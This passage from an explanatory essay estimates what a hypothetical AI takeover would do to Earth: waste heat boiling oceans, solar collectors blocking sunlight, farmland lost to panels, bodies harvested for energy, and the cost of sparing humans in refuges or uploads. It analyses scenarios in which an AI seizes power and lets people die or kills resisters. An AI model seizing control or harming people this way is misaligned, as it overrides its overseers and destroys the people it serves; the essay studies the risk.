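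How long ten doublings would take is much less clear. At the 2% a year typical of the industrial era, reaching the runaway level would take about 370 years. If robot factories doubled every year, it would take eleven years. The faster forecasts include the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people get in the way of its plan of "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels." The physicist Shahin Kaveh doubts such forecasts. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he objects that nobody, however intelligent, can duplicate global supply chains overnight, and that hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. This is a good objection to the date, and to any forecast in which factories double every few weeks from the start. It is less reassuring about what would happen after a takeover, because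 a slow expansion would still reach the limit and people could no longer stop it.

### Would the oceans boil?

The phrase "boiling the oceans" appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in reviews of it. One can calculate the energy this would take, though the phrase sounds like a figure of speech.

The seas weigh about $1.4\times10^{21}$ kg and average about 4°C. Heating a kilogram of seawater by one degree takes about 4,000 J, so bringing all of it to 100°C takes

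$$1.4\times10^{21}\times 4{,}000\times 96\approx 5\times10^{26}\ \text{J}.$$

Turning the oceans into steam takes another 2.26 MJ per kilogram, or $3.2\times10^{27}$ J. The total is about $3.7\times10^{27}$ J, which the Sun emits in ten seconds. At the rate humans use energy now, boiling them away would take six million years even if no heat escaped.

The seas wouldn't boil at 100°C, because steam adds to the weight of the atmosphere and higher pressure raises the boiling point. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that some liquid ocean would survive until 647 K (374°C), where the difference between liquid water and vapour disappears. This doesn't change the order of magnitude of the energy needed.

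If industry grew to twice the runaway level, it would give off 120 W per square metre. Together with sunlight this makes 355 W, of which Earth can shed about 295. The other 60 W would go into the sea and evaporate the oceans in about 3,800 years. If the heat went mainly into the top 100 metres of water, that layer would warm by 12 K in a little over a year, though mixing with the deep ocean could stretch this to decades. In either case, people would face lethal heat while nearly all the water was still there.

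Evaporating the oceans in one year would take an AI $1.2\times10^{20}$ W, about six million times today's energy use. That is nearly 23 doublings of today's use, twelve more than it takes to start a runaway greenhouse effect.

The most likely reason an AI would go that far is cooling. An industry that gives off far more heat than Earth can radiate has to put the heat somewhere, and the oceans can absorb $3.7\times10^{27}$ J before they evaporate completely. An AI planning to move into space could use them as coolant for a single enormous burst of production on Earth. Once the water was gone, the surface would have to reach about 1,400 K to radiate that much power, and few machines would survive there.

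Fuel would limit some energy sources. Burning all the world's coal would supply the runaway level of 31,000 TW for only four to eight months. Fission could supply much more energy if the AI used breeder reactors, which turn ordinary uranium and thorium into usable fuel. The continental crust holds enough of both to evaporate the oceans thousands of times over, but most of it is spread thinly through ordinary rock. Extracting enough to evaporate them once would mean processing roughly the top nine metres of every continent.

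Fusion is easier to fuel. Seawater contains about $4.6\times10^{16}$ kg of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusing all of it would release about $1.6\times10^{31}$ J, over 4,000 times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans. At the runaway level, this fuel would last 16 million years. Waste heat would therefore limit an AI with good fusion reactors long before fuel did.

Solar power is different because most of the light a panel absorbs would have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that panels add heat only by absorbing light the ground would have reflected. Earth would be well over the runaway limit if it absorbed all 340 W per square metre of its sunlight, but panels on the ground can't cause that because clouds reflect much of the light before it reaches them. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that making all land as dark as the sea would add only about 5 W per square metre.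 Solar panels would do damage mainly by taking up land.

### Water, fields and air

Shortages of water and land would probably kill people well before the heat did. Many factories and power stations evaporate fresh water for cooling. Removing all the heat from today's 19 TW this way would take about 250 cubic kilometres of water a year. After only four doublings of power use, it would take 4,000 cubic kilometres, about as much as people now withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells for every purpose. An AI could use seawater instead, but fresh water corrodes equipment less and is often closer, so the AI would need a reason to choose seawater.

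Solar panels also need land. An average of about 170 W of sunlight reaches each square metre of ground, so a panel that converts 30% of it yields 51 W per square metre. Producing ten times the power used today would take 2.5% of all land, which could be desert, and a hundred times would take a quarter. After two more doublings, to about 7,600 TW, panels would cover all land, but power use would still be below the level at which heat becomes the main danger.

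An AI that compares land uses by the energy they yield would find farming extremely wasteful. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, so each hectare feeds about five people, whose food supplies about 550 W. The same hectare covered with solar panels would yield 510,000 W, more than 900 times as much. Even an AI that preferred to build in deserts would eventually expand onto cropland.

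Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how people could starve in this way without any AI seizing power. They sort hypothetical cases of *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intended the killing, and in the first case no one did. In that story, firms hand their correspondence to language models, and robots then become common as assistants and friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and by 2030 robots have taken nearly all paid work. Most people no longer earn anything, and only a few still own robots. Companies increasingly sell to machines, so share prices rise while people get poorer.

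Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure. Food runs short, and pollution toxic to humans builds up in some regions because it doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they are a small minority of voters and have almost no money. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

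When some people in the story turn to violence to regain control, machines deliberately kill them "as pests". But most of those who die starve because they can't outbid machines for land, much as poor families have starved during famines while food was on sale nearby.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility and attach no probability to it. The scenario is weakest on politics, because governments already protect farmland and subsidise food, and a country could feed its people with a small tax on a robot economy many times larger than today's economy. For the scenario to happen, people would have to lose their votes and savings before using either to secure a food supply. After an AI takeover, however, they would already have lost that protection.

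Burning coal could also make the atmosphere dangerous. If an AI burned all the coal and the carbon dioxide stayed in the atmosphere, carbon dioxide levels would rise by roughly 5,000 to 9,000 parts per million. Goldblatt and Watson report that somewhat more than 10,000 would be needed for a *moist greenhouse*, a stable but extremely hot climate in which water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere. Burning all the coal would come close to that threshold even without any waste heat, though an AI with fusion or enough solar panels would have little reason to burn it.

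### Why an AI might stop before the limit

Machines need cooling too, so even an indifferent AI would have some reason to keep Earth from overheating. This doesn't protect people very much, because many machines run well at 60°C and an AI could design its equipment for hotter surroundings than humans can bear. It might also cool the planet with sunshades in space so its factories could release more heat, but plants would then get less light.

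Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks an AI trying to grow as fast as possible might well boil the oceans, but expects this won't happen, mainly because it would save so little time. Once an AI can build quickly in space, where it can add radiators along with factories, extra industry on Earth gives it only a short head start. Greenblatt's median guess was that boiling the oceans would save several days, though a few months seemed plausible. Greenblatt also expects human wishes to carry some weight even after a takeover, and expects that by the time anyone can boil an ocean, AIs will have found reliable ways to make and keep agreements, so no one will need the extra speed to win a conflict.

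In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had full power and no motive to keep humans alive, since such AIs would act even for a gain of a few days. Greenblatt also argues that an extremely weak motive could be enough to save people, because sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Christiano made a similar guess in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimating the delay from keeping Earth livable at "more like a month than a year".

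Both guesses depend on how quickly industry in space can replace industry on Earth. If the AI has good rockets and self-copying factories by the time it nears the heat limit, a month seems reasonable. If launching material remains slow and expensive, Earth could be the AI's only industrial base for years, and the AI would have to give up much more to keep the planet cool.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives three conditions under which a weak motive would fail:

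- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it values. Such an AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it won, and it would be readier to accept a deal with humans.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down, so any AI that spares people loses a substantial share of the resources to its rivals.
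- The AI cares slightly but never gets around to acting on it. Human organisations are notoriously bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, although an AI managing a huge expansion might do better.

Greenblatt estimates that, if AIs take over, industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity and about a 15% chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt calls these guesses, and they depend heavily on the judgement that AIs will probably have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Both numbers would be much higher if such a motive were unlikely. The second is lower partly because an AI could wreck Earth's surface and still keep some people alive in shelters.

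## Collectors around the Sun and Earth's sunlight

The heat limit applies only to industry on a planet, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as Earth receives. "E/accs", who want AI developed as fast as possible, often claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay for MIRI is a reply to them.

The claim is more plausible for matter than for light. Earth has only about 0.2% of the planets' mass, so an AI could build a great deal before it needed Earth. But it can take Earth's sunlight without touching the planet. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* examines what would happen to people if a moderately "nice" AI left Earth alone and turned the rest of the solar system into solar collectors. Earth would go dark if enough of those collectors orbited closer to the Sun than it does.

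### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation* (1960) that a growing civilisation might eventually use all the light of its star. At 1% growth a year, industry would expand a trillionfold within about 3,000 years. Dyson suggested building the collectors from Jupiter, though taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years.

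Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that Dyson meant a loose swarm of separate objects, each on its own orbit. Science fiction turned the idea into a solid shell, which would buckle. The shell would also drift into the Sun, because the Sun's gravity exerts no net pull on a sphere that surrounds it, so nothing would hold the shell in place. The version that could work is a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its light.

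*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly machines could build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The material would come from Mercury, which is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. Taking the planet apart requires $1.8\times10^{30}$ J, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's output. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material off the planet, and half of that material becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre. The collectors send a third of the light they catch back to Mercury as useful power for more mining.

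On these assumptions, each kilogram of Mercury eventually supplies about 380 W. Lifting a kilogram takes 90 MJ, so each one supplies enough energy to lift another in under three days. Manufacturing is the slow step, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn raw material into a working collector in the right orbit. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong describes the result as a series of leaps, in which nothing happens for five years, then the first generation of collectors starts working, and later the second. The leaps gradually smooth out into steady growth of about 2.7-fold a year. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

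Heat is the obvious problem, as it was on Earth. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that if all the Sun's power went into Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The plan never needs that much power, but in its last year it would still put about $3\times10^{23}$ W of heat into the planet. That implies a surface above 15,000 K, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 K. Holding the surface to 4,000 K would stretch the job to about 50 years, and holding it to 1,000 K would take over 13,000 years, even if half the energy went into lifting material.

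The 31-year figure therefore can't be right for this design, but it may not be far off for a lighter one. The planned collectors contain enough iron for a sheet half a millimetre thick, while Armstrong and Sandberg expect that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame would be enough. Leaving out the frame, enough film to cover a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit would have a mass of $3.3\times10^{20}$ kg, which is a thousandth of Mercury's mass or about a seventh of the asteroid belt's. The belt's many small bodies also shed heat much more easily than one planet. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* describes an even lighter design, in which reflecting sails hover on the pressure of sunlight. A complete bubble of these sails at Earth's distance from the Sun would have about the same mass as the asteroid Pallas.

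Nobody has built any of this, and the five-year manufacturing time is a guess. A swarm might take ten years to build, or several hundred. Probably nothing would stop an AI from building one if it had already won control and could wait.

### What Earth would receive, year by year

If the original timetable held, more than 99% of the swarm would still be on its way when the last of Mercury was gone, because a collector starts working five years after its material leaves the planet. The table applies the growth rate of 2.7-fold a year to those last five years and assumes that the collectors never overlap. The last column gives the cooling Earth would eventually reach if the dimming stopped at that point. It uses the temperature formula for waste heat, with lost sunlight in place of added heat.

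| Year | Share of the sphere covered | Sunlight reaching Earth | Eventual cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.7% | 99% | 0.5 K |
| 32 | 2% | 98% | 1.4 K |
| 33 | 5% | 95% | 4 K |
| 34 | 14% | 86% | 11 K |
| 35 | 37% | 63% | 32 K |
| 36 | 100% | none | formula no longer useful |

For three decades people would notice almost nothing, apart from the disappearance of Mercury. The harvests would then fail within about two years.

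Perfect spacing is hard to arrange, and collectors on random orbits would often shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the share of light such a swarm catches as $1-e^{-\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere. Here $\tau=1$, so the finished swarm would catch 63% of the light and let 37% through, which is still far too little for Earth.

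The formula understates the cooling because spreading ice reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. Obase, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, dimmed the Sun in a climate model and kept it dim. At 94% of today's sunlight, ice covered every ocean after about 1,330 years, and at 91% it took 430 years. In earlier models, this happened only when sunlight fell to between 89.5% and 92%. A swarm growing on the timetable above would cut sunlight from 94% to 91% in about five months and continue to reduce it.

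Ice would also make the damage hard to undo. In the model used in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Snowball Earth Hysteresis Experiment* (2009), a frozen Earth thaws only when sunlight reaches about 1,433 W per square metre, 5% more than it gets now. If an AI blocked the Sun for long enough to freeze the Earth, restoring today's sunlight would therefore not be enough to thaw it.

If Earth lost all sunlight, its average surface temperature would fall below −18°C within a week and −73°C within a year, according to Popular Science's *If The Sun Went Out, How Long Would Life On Earth Survive?* A week seems too short for a planet that is mostly sea. Earth radiates about 235 W per square metre, and at that rate the top 50 metres of ocean cool by only 0.1°C a day, so coasts might stay above freezing for months while the middles of continents froze. But in many places food would run out before warmth did,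 because photosynthesis would stop at once and most plants would die within weeks. Some people might survive near volcanic heat, in Iceland for instance.

But Earth might not freeze. A swarm eventually radiates nearly all the energy it collects as infrared, the heat radiation that Dyson proposed looking for around other stars. If the two thirds of the light that the collectors fail to convert were emitted evenly in all directions as infrared, Earth would receive about 227 W per square metre of surface. It would absorb nearly all of this, which is close to the 235 W it absorbs from sunlight today. With no greenhouse effect, that would keep the surface at about −22°C, or 5°C if the remaining third also came out as infrared. The greenhouse effect would add some warmth, but less than now, because the air would absorb much of the heat before it reached the ground.

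Earth could be pitch-dark but still have bearable temperatures, depending on which way the AI pointed its radiators. Crops can't grow by infrared, so nearly everyone would starve even if they didn't freeze.

### The man with $170 billion

Earth's share of sunlight is the area of its disc, $\pi R^2$, divided by the area of a sphere as large as its orbit:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6.37\times10^{6}\ \text{m}}{1.496\times10^{11}\ \text{m}}\right)^2\approx4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

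An AI that owned the Sun's whole output would give up less than a billionth of that energy by letting Earth keep its light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77, which is the same proportion of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would not send the money. Yudkowsky adds that people could not count on earning the sunlight by trade either.

Yudkowsky's argument is explicitly narrow. It refutes the inference that an AI will leave Earth its sunlight because doing so means giving up very little energy. A collector placed in the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth would still produce some energy for the AI. Random generosity would not help much either, because there are far more things that cost $77 than the roughly two billion Arnault could pay for.

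The analogy doesn't show that an AI would be unwilling to give up the sunlight. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky writes that "if he wanted to" is "doing almost all of the work" in that sentence. Rich people do spend small sums on things they care about slightly. Another objection is that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. That might sway a person, or an AI that had learned some respect for prior claims, but the light is worth the same to an indifferent AI no matter who had it first.

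Yudkowsky goes further and says that the size of the solar system hardly matters in either direction. An AI that wanted people alive could sustain them on Earth's sunlight alone. That is true of an AI that cares a lot, but size matters a good deal for one that cares very little. If it were willing to devote a millionth of its resources to people, that share would cover Earth's sunlight if it had the whole Sun, but would provide very little if it had a single power station. The exact price therefore matters, and the $77 figure assumes a carefully engineered gap in the collectors.

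### What a gap would cost

If the Sun were a point, the gap could be as wide as the beam heading for Earth. It would take up $4.5\times10^{-10}$ of the swarm and move round with Earth. The AI could instead leave a permanent gap, an empty ring all the way round the swarm in the plane of Earth's orbit, which would take up about $4\times10^{-5}$ of the swarm.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Sunlight bound for Earth leaves from the whole face of the Sun and narrows as it travels. At Mercury's orbit, 39% of the way, the beam has a radius of

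$$0.61\times 696{,}000\ \text{km}+0.39\times 6{,}371\ \text{km}\approx 430{,}000\ \text{km}.$$

A hole that size takes up $1.4\times10^{-5}$ of the sphere, about 30,000 times the figure for a point Sun. A permanent ring wide enough for the same beam takes up 0.7% of it.

Almost all the light that gets through such a hole misses Earth. The AI could catch it further out with more collectors arranged around the narrowing beam. If it caught everything that was going to miss, the share of sunlight it gave up would fall back towards $4.5\times10^{-10}$, though it would also have to spend resources on the extra collectors. The hole has to follow Earth around the Sun, so collectors must turn edge-on as they cross it. A collector in the plane of Earth's orbit that circles the Sun every 88 days, as Mercury does, would cross the hole once every 116 days and stay edge-on for up to about six and a half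 hours each time. That seems easy for an AI that can already fly the swarm.

Keeping people alive without sunlight would take much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 W, so 8.3 billion people need 830 GW of food energy, or 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Crops turn perhaps 1% of the light they receive into food energy, so growing that food under lamps would take about 83 TW of light. Today's energy use adds another 19 TW. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, all plants, plankton, crops and solar panels together use about 0.5% of the sunlight Earth's surface absorbs. The rest mainly keeps the planet warm, which infrared from the swarm could do instead.

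| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy only, 100 W each | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.04 cents |
| Light for indoor crops, plus today's energy use | $3\times10^{-13}$ | 5 cents |
| Exactly the sunlight that reaches Earth | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $77 |
| A moving hole, stray light lost | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | $2.3 million |
| A permanent ring, stray light lost | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

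Giving up this sunlight would delay an AI trying to reach other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching fusion-powered probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the swarm's output. Giving up only the light that reaches Earth would add ten microseconds, the moving hole would add a third of a second, and the permanent ring would add under three minutes.

A gap alone would not be enough, because Earth would receive the swarm's infrared on top of its usual sunlight. The total would be at least 460 W per square metre, far above the roughly 300 W at which the oceans begin to evaporate. The AI would also have to turn its radiators away from Earth or put up a mirror that reflects infrared and lets visible light through. The swarm would span 46 degrees of Earth's sky, so a mirror 1.5 million km sunward of Earth would need a radius of about 640,000 km to hide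 all of it. The mirror's area would be $3\times10^{-5}$ of the swarm's, and larger than the gap's.

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would make the heat worse. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that life on Earth could survive a complete sphere only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit and Earth had its own cooling system. Without cooling, Earth would warm by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would generate only 4% of the Sun's power, so a resource-hungry AI would give up far more power by sparing humans this way than by any other.

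### Taking the Sun apart

An AI might want the Sun for its matter more than for its light. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a computer's maximum speed and memory depend on its mass and energy, and that nearly all the mass within four light-years is in the Sun. On this view, a sufficiently advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years.

The date looks too early. Lifting half of the Sun's mass out of its own gravity would take roughly $2\times10^{41}$ J, as much energy as the Sun gives off in more than 15 million years. To do it in 10,000 years, an AI would need about 1,700 times the Sun's present power. Hydrogen fusion could supply that energy many times over, but the AI would have to fuse hydrogen far faster than the Sun does and get rid of the heat.

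If an AI did remove half the Sun's mass, a gap in the swarm of collectors would not save Earth, because the remaining star would give off less than a tenth as much light. If the removed matter ended up beyond Earth's orbit, the weaker gravity would also let Earth drift out to twice its present distance, where it would receive about 2% of today's sunlight. People would then need an artificial light source. Matching all the sunlight Earth now intercepts would require fusing about 270 kg of hydrogen a second, which over five billion years would use up two parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's mass.

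## Moving humans to the oceans, into shelters or off Earth

In the cases so far, people die because they live where an AI would build, or because it takes the light they depend on. One possible compromise is for humans to live on or under the sea and leave the continents to the AI for its factories. The AI's goals would not have to change, so long as humans could survive at sea and the AI had little use for the oceans.

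People have planned to live at sea before, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Independent describes how the engineer Wayne Gramlich and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman tried to found a libertarian nation at sea, with half a million dollars from the investor Peter Thiel. BBC Science Focus' *How underwater cities could solve Earth's overpopulation problem* presents submerged cities as a remedy for crowding. The German engineer Rüdiger Koch lived underwater for 120 days, about ten metres deep off Panama, a world record according to nss magazine. People who had given up the land would lack the working farms, factories and shipyards there that all of these projects could rely on.

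### What people would need at sea

People living at sea would have to farm on floating platforms, because fish could not feed everyone. A person needs about 2,200 kilocalories a day, and a kilogram of fish supplies roughly 1,000. On fish alone, 8.3 billion people would eat about 6.7 billion tonnes a year, more than 80 times what the world's fishing fleets now catch at sea. At the yields of today's cropland, which feeds about five people per hectare, the platforms would cover 16 million square kilometres, about 4.5% of the sea. If crops turned a steady 1% of sunlight into food, each person would need only 60 square metres, and the farms would cover 0.14% of the sea. Solar panels to supply today's energy use would cover another 0.1%.

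Someone would also have to build the platforms. The largest cruise ships carry about 10,000 people each, so humanity would fill 830,000 of them. After an AI takeover, only the AI would have the industry to build that many, and an AI that did so to house people would not be indifferent to humans.

People living underwater also need a supply of breathable air. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green examined how long a nuclear submarine could keep its crew alive without help from land. Its reactor can run for 15 to 20 years, powering equipment that desalinates seawater and makes oxygen by splitting water. At typical efficiencies, making one person's oxygen this way takes about 220 W, over twice the energy that person gets from food. Removing carbon dioxide is harder because submarines usually do it with chemicals that run out.

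Spare parts would run out too. Salt water corrodes a submarine's hull and sea life grows on it, and Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine could last about five years without an overhaul in port. They suggest carrying a large stock of parts and a metal 3D printer, but a printer can't make everything a reactor needs. A floating town would last longer than a submarine if its residents could repair it at the surface, though they would still need metals, medicines and electronics that people now make on land.

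People living at sea would still face the heat, because surface water warms along with the rest of the planet. Deep water would stay cold for much longer. If industry grew to twice the runaway level, the 60 W per square metre that Earth could not shed would warm the whole ocean by about one degree every six years. At that rate, an evenly mixed ocean that started at 4°C would take about 150 years to reach 30°C. A deep submarine could therefore stay cool for longer than its crew lived, unless the AI also wanted the cold water.

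### What the AI would want there

A resource-hungry AI would probably want the oceans, because cold seawater is an excellent coolant. A newsletter by Coffey reports that a company called Subsea Cloud already runs 13,500 servers underwater in Southeast Asia. The deep ocean would be especially useful to an AI limited by waste heat, since it is the largest heat sink on the planet.

The sea is also a good place for solar panels. Water already absorbs nearly all the light that reaches it, so covering it with panels would add very little heat. With the panels assumed earlier, the whole sea could supply about 18,000 terawatts (TW), compared with 7,600 TW from all the land. An AI that had covered the continents would need less than two more doublings to cover the sea as well. If its industry doubled every year, moving to the sea would give humanity less than two extra years.

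The floating farms and panels would use between 0.24% and 4.6% of the sea. An AI that put its own panels there instead would gain between 45 and 840 TW, or 2 to 44 times the world's current energy use. That would be a substantial gain for an AI still confined to Earth.

Deuterium would cause much less conflict. At the runaway level of 31,000 TW, an AI running on deuterium fusion would need to process only about 90 cubic kilometres of seawater a year. Minerals would also be easy to share at first. The seabed is mostly basalt, which is about 8% iron, and people living at the surface would have no use for it.

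It might work better for the machines to take the sea and leave the land to people than to move people to the oceans. The Pacific and the minerals beneath it might be enough to get an AI's industry started without much damage to life elsewhere. The Pacific covers about 165 million square kilometres, more than all the land, and solar panels on 1% of it would produce 84 TW, over four times the world's present energy use. An industry of that size would barely warm the planet. It could presumably launch the machines to start a Dyson swarm, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with a single square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.

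But an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop at 1% of the Pacific or to stay off land. Panels over the whole ocean would kill the plankton beneath them, and waste heat from fusion plants in the Pacific would warm Kansas as much as if the plants were in Kansas. The suggestion does show that an AI with even a slight reason to spare people could build its first factories far from them.

### Would the AI still come for the bodies?

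Moving humans to sea would remove the conflict over land, but their bodies would be just as usable for energy there. The average body holds about 0.49 gigajoules (GJ) of energy, or 0.41 GJ after drying. By the test in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an indifferent AI would collect a body if fetching it took less energy than the body would provide.

Suppose the AI sends a ten-metre boat that needs 4 kW to travel at 2.5 metres per second, or 1.6 megajoules per kilometre. A generator that turned a third of the body's heat into power would produce enough for about 85 km, so the boat would break even on a round trip to one person just over 40 km away. It could go further by travelling more slowly, since water resistance falls with the square of speed, or by collecting several people at once. Floating towns would be much better targets than scattered boats. A cargo ship using 10 MW at seven metres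 per second could travel about 1,000 km on the energy from 10,000 bodies.

Scattering across the open sea would protect people from an AI that collected bodies only for their energy, but gathering in towns would not. Even then, the AI would gain very little from each body, since one hectare of floating solar panels would generate as much useful energy in under five minutes.

The equipment that kept people alive would be worth far more to the AI than the people. An Ohio-class submarine, the type that Turchin and Green recommend, has a crew of 155 and weighs about 17,000 tonnes, roughly 2,000 times as much as the people inside. Its reactor runs on uranium, and fissioning one kilogram of uranium-235 releases about $8\times10^{13}$ J, a thousand times the energy in the whole crew's bodies. An AI that wanted fuel or refined metal would have more reason to take the submarine than the sailors, but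 taking the submarine would also kill them.

A reply to *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* argues that an AI would spare even harmless people only if they were useful to it or if killing them would take more resources than they divert from it. Moving all of humanity to sea does badly by this standard because billions of people would need tens or hundreds of terawatts. A few hundred people in hiding would do better because they would divert almost nothing and take some effort to find.

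### Shelters for disasters that end

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) considered how refuges could keep a small population alive through a range of disasters. Beckstead (2015) pointed out that submarine crews, bunkers and isolated peoples already serve this purpose to some extent. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* presents an argument, common among forecasters, that humans have survived every disaster so far and that killing nearly all of them is extremely hard.

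Turchin and Green worked out the most detailed version for the sea. An Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each. Replacing them with supplies would free 1,416 tonnes, and at 5 kg per person per day this would last the crew

$$\frac{1{,}416{,}000\ \text{kg}}{155\times5\ \text{kg/day}}\approx1{,}827\ \text{days},$$

or five years. The crew would wait in deep water until the disaster passed, send probes to the surface, find somewhere to land and start having children. Turchin and Green think one crew could be enough to start again, because genetic evidence suggests that groups of about 70 people settled the Americas and Polynesia. But a common rule in ecology asks for 500 breeding individuals for long-term survival. Turchin and Green put the chance that a submarine refuge would save humanity at between 1% and 10%, depending on the disaster.

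Turchin and Green write that a submarine refuge makes sense only if some habitable land survives, and that refuges won't help if the biosphere takes more than 10 to 50 years to recover. An asteroid winter or a pandemic eventually ends, but an AI's industry would keep growing. If it doubled every year from the time the crew submerged, it would be 32 times larger when they ran out of food five years later.

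Turchin and Green consider a disaster in which a computer virus with some elements of AI turns the world's robots against people. The attack ends when the robots run out of energy and spare parts, so a crew in a remote part of the ocean could outlast it. Turchin and Green also consider an attack by a malicious superintelligence, and they call the outcome "always overkill" for a refuge. A superintelligence would repair its own factories and could search the oceans indefinitely.

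Refuges could still help in some takeovers. An AI might kill most people with an engineered disease, start its industry in space and lose interest in Earth before ruining it. Or it might begin as a threat to humans and later find some small reason to keep the few thousand who had survived in refuges. Both outcomes depend on what the AI does after the attack, which people in a refuge can't influence.

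*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI with only an extremely weak motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter that it maintained itself. The engineering looks manageable. Growing one person's food under lamps takes about 10 kW of light, and today's average energy use per person adds a little over 2 kW. All of this becomes heat that the shelter must pump out. If the surroundings were at 100°C, an ideal heat pump would need another 3 kW per person. At 374°C, the highest temperature at which liquid ocean could exist, it would need 14 kW. Real heat pumps would use two or three times as much, but one ordinary power station could still supply a shelter for 10,000 people.

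### Leaving Earth, or leaving the body

If the AI wanted the whole planet, it could move people into space. Lifting everyone's bodies out of Earth's gravity would take at least $2.8\times10^{19}$ J, about 17 days of the world's present energy use. Rockets waste most of their energy, so the real figure would be many times higher, even without counting everything people would need when they arrived.

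A station weighing a thousand times as much as its occupants would allow about 54 tonnes per person. That is about right for a crew that gets regular deliveries, since the International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and usually houses seven people, or 60 tonnes each. A permanent home would also need farms and thick shielding against radiation, which could make it ten or a hundred times heavier. Without these additions, stations for all of humanity would have the mass of a stony asteroid about seven kilometres across, which is only $2\times10^{-13}$ of the planets' mass. With them, the fraction would be $2\times10^{-11}$ at most.

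Timing would be a bigger problem than mass. The station would weigh about 450 billion tonnes, as much as all the steel the world would make in 240 years at today's rate. An industry a thousand times larger could produce that much in three months, and one a million times larger in about two hours. If an AI waited, the station would therefore take up almost none of its industry's output, but people would have to survive until it was built. An industry on Earth a thousand times the size of today's would already be close to making the planet unlivable, so most people would need shelter in the meantime.

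In one imaginative scenario, an AI that wants all of Earth's oxygen persuades people to leave willingly by telling them that the Sun is about to explode. It pumps most of the ocean into orbit, freezes it into a hollow ship a thousand miles long, and sends them toward another star. Their cooperation saves the AI enough trouble to justify the evacuation. This makes some sense if people could still obstruct the AI. After a full takeover, they could do little to obstruct it, and the AI would have planned to pump the water up anyway, so carrying passengers would mainly be extra work.

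The AI might need the fewest resources to preserve people if it discarded their bodies and kept *uploads*, which are working copies of their minds run on computers. Nobody has made an upload, and nobody knows how much computing power one would take. If the computers weighed a thousandth as much as the people they replaced, the hardware for everyone would take up $2\times10^{-19}$ of the planets' mass, a million times less than the space station. The AI could then use people's atoms and the land they had lived on, so uploading is the only form of relocation that fully answers the argument about atoms. An AI that needed to act quickly could freeze people's brains and scan them later, once it had machines to spare.

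It is debatable whether a person who is uploaded survives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. By that definition, an AI that scanned and uploaded everyone without asking would kill only the people who would not accept it on reflection. Many philosophers would say that the copy is a different person even if the original consented. An AI would need a view on this question if it wanted to keep humans alive, but not if it only wanted to preserve information about them.

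### The price of delay

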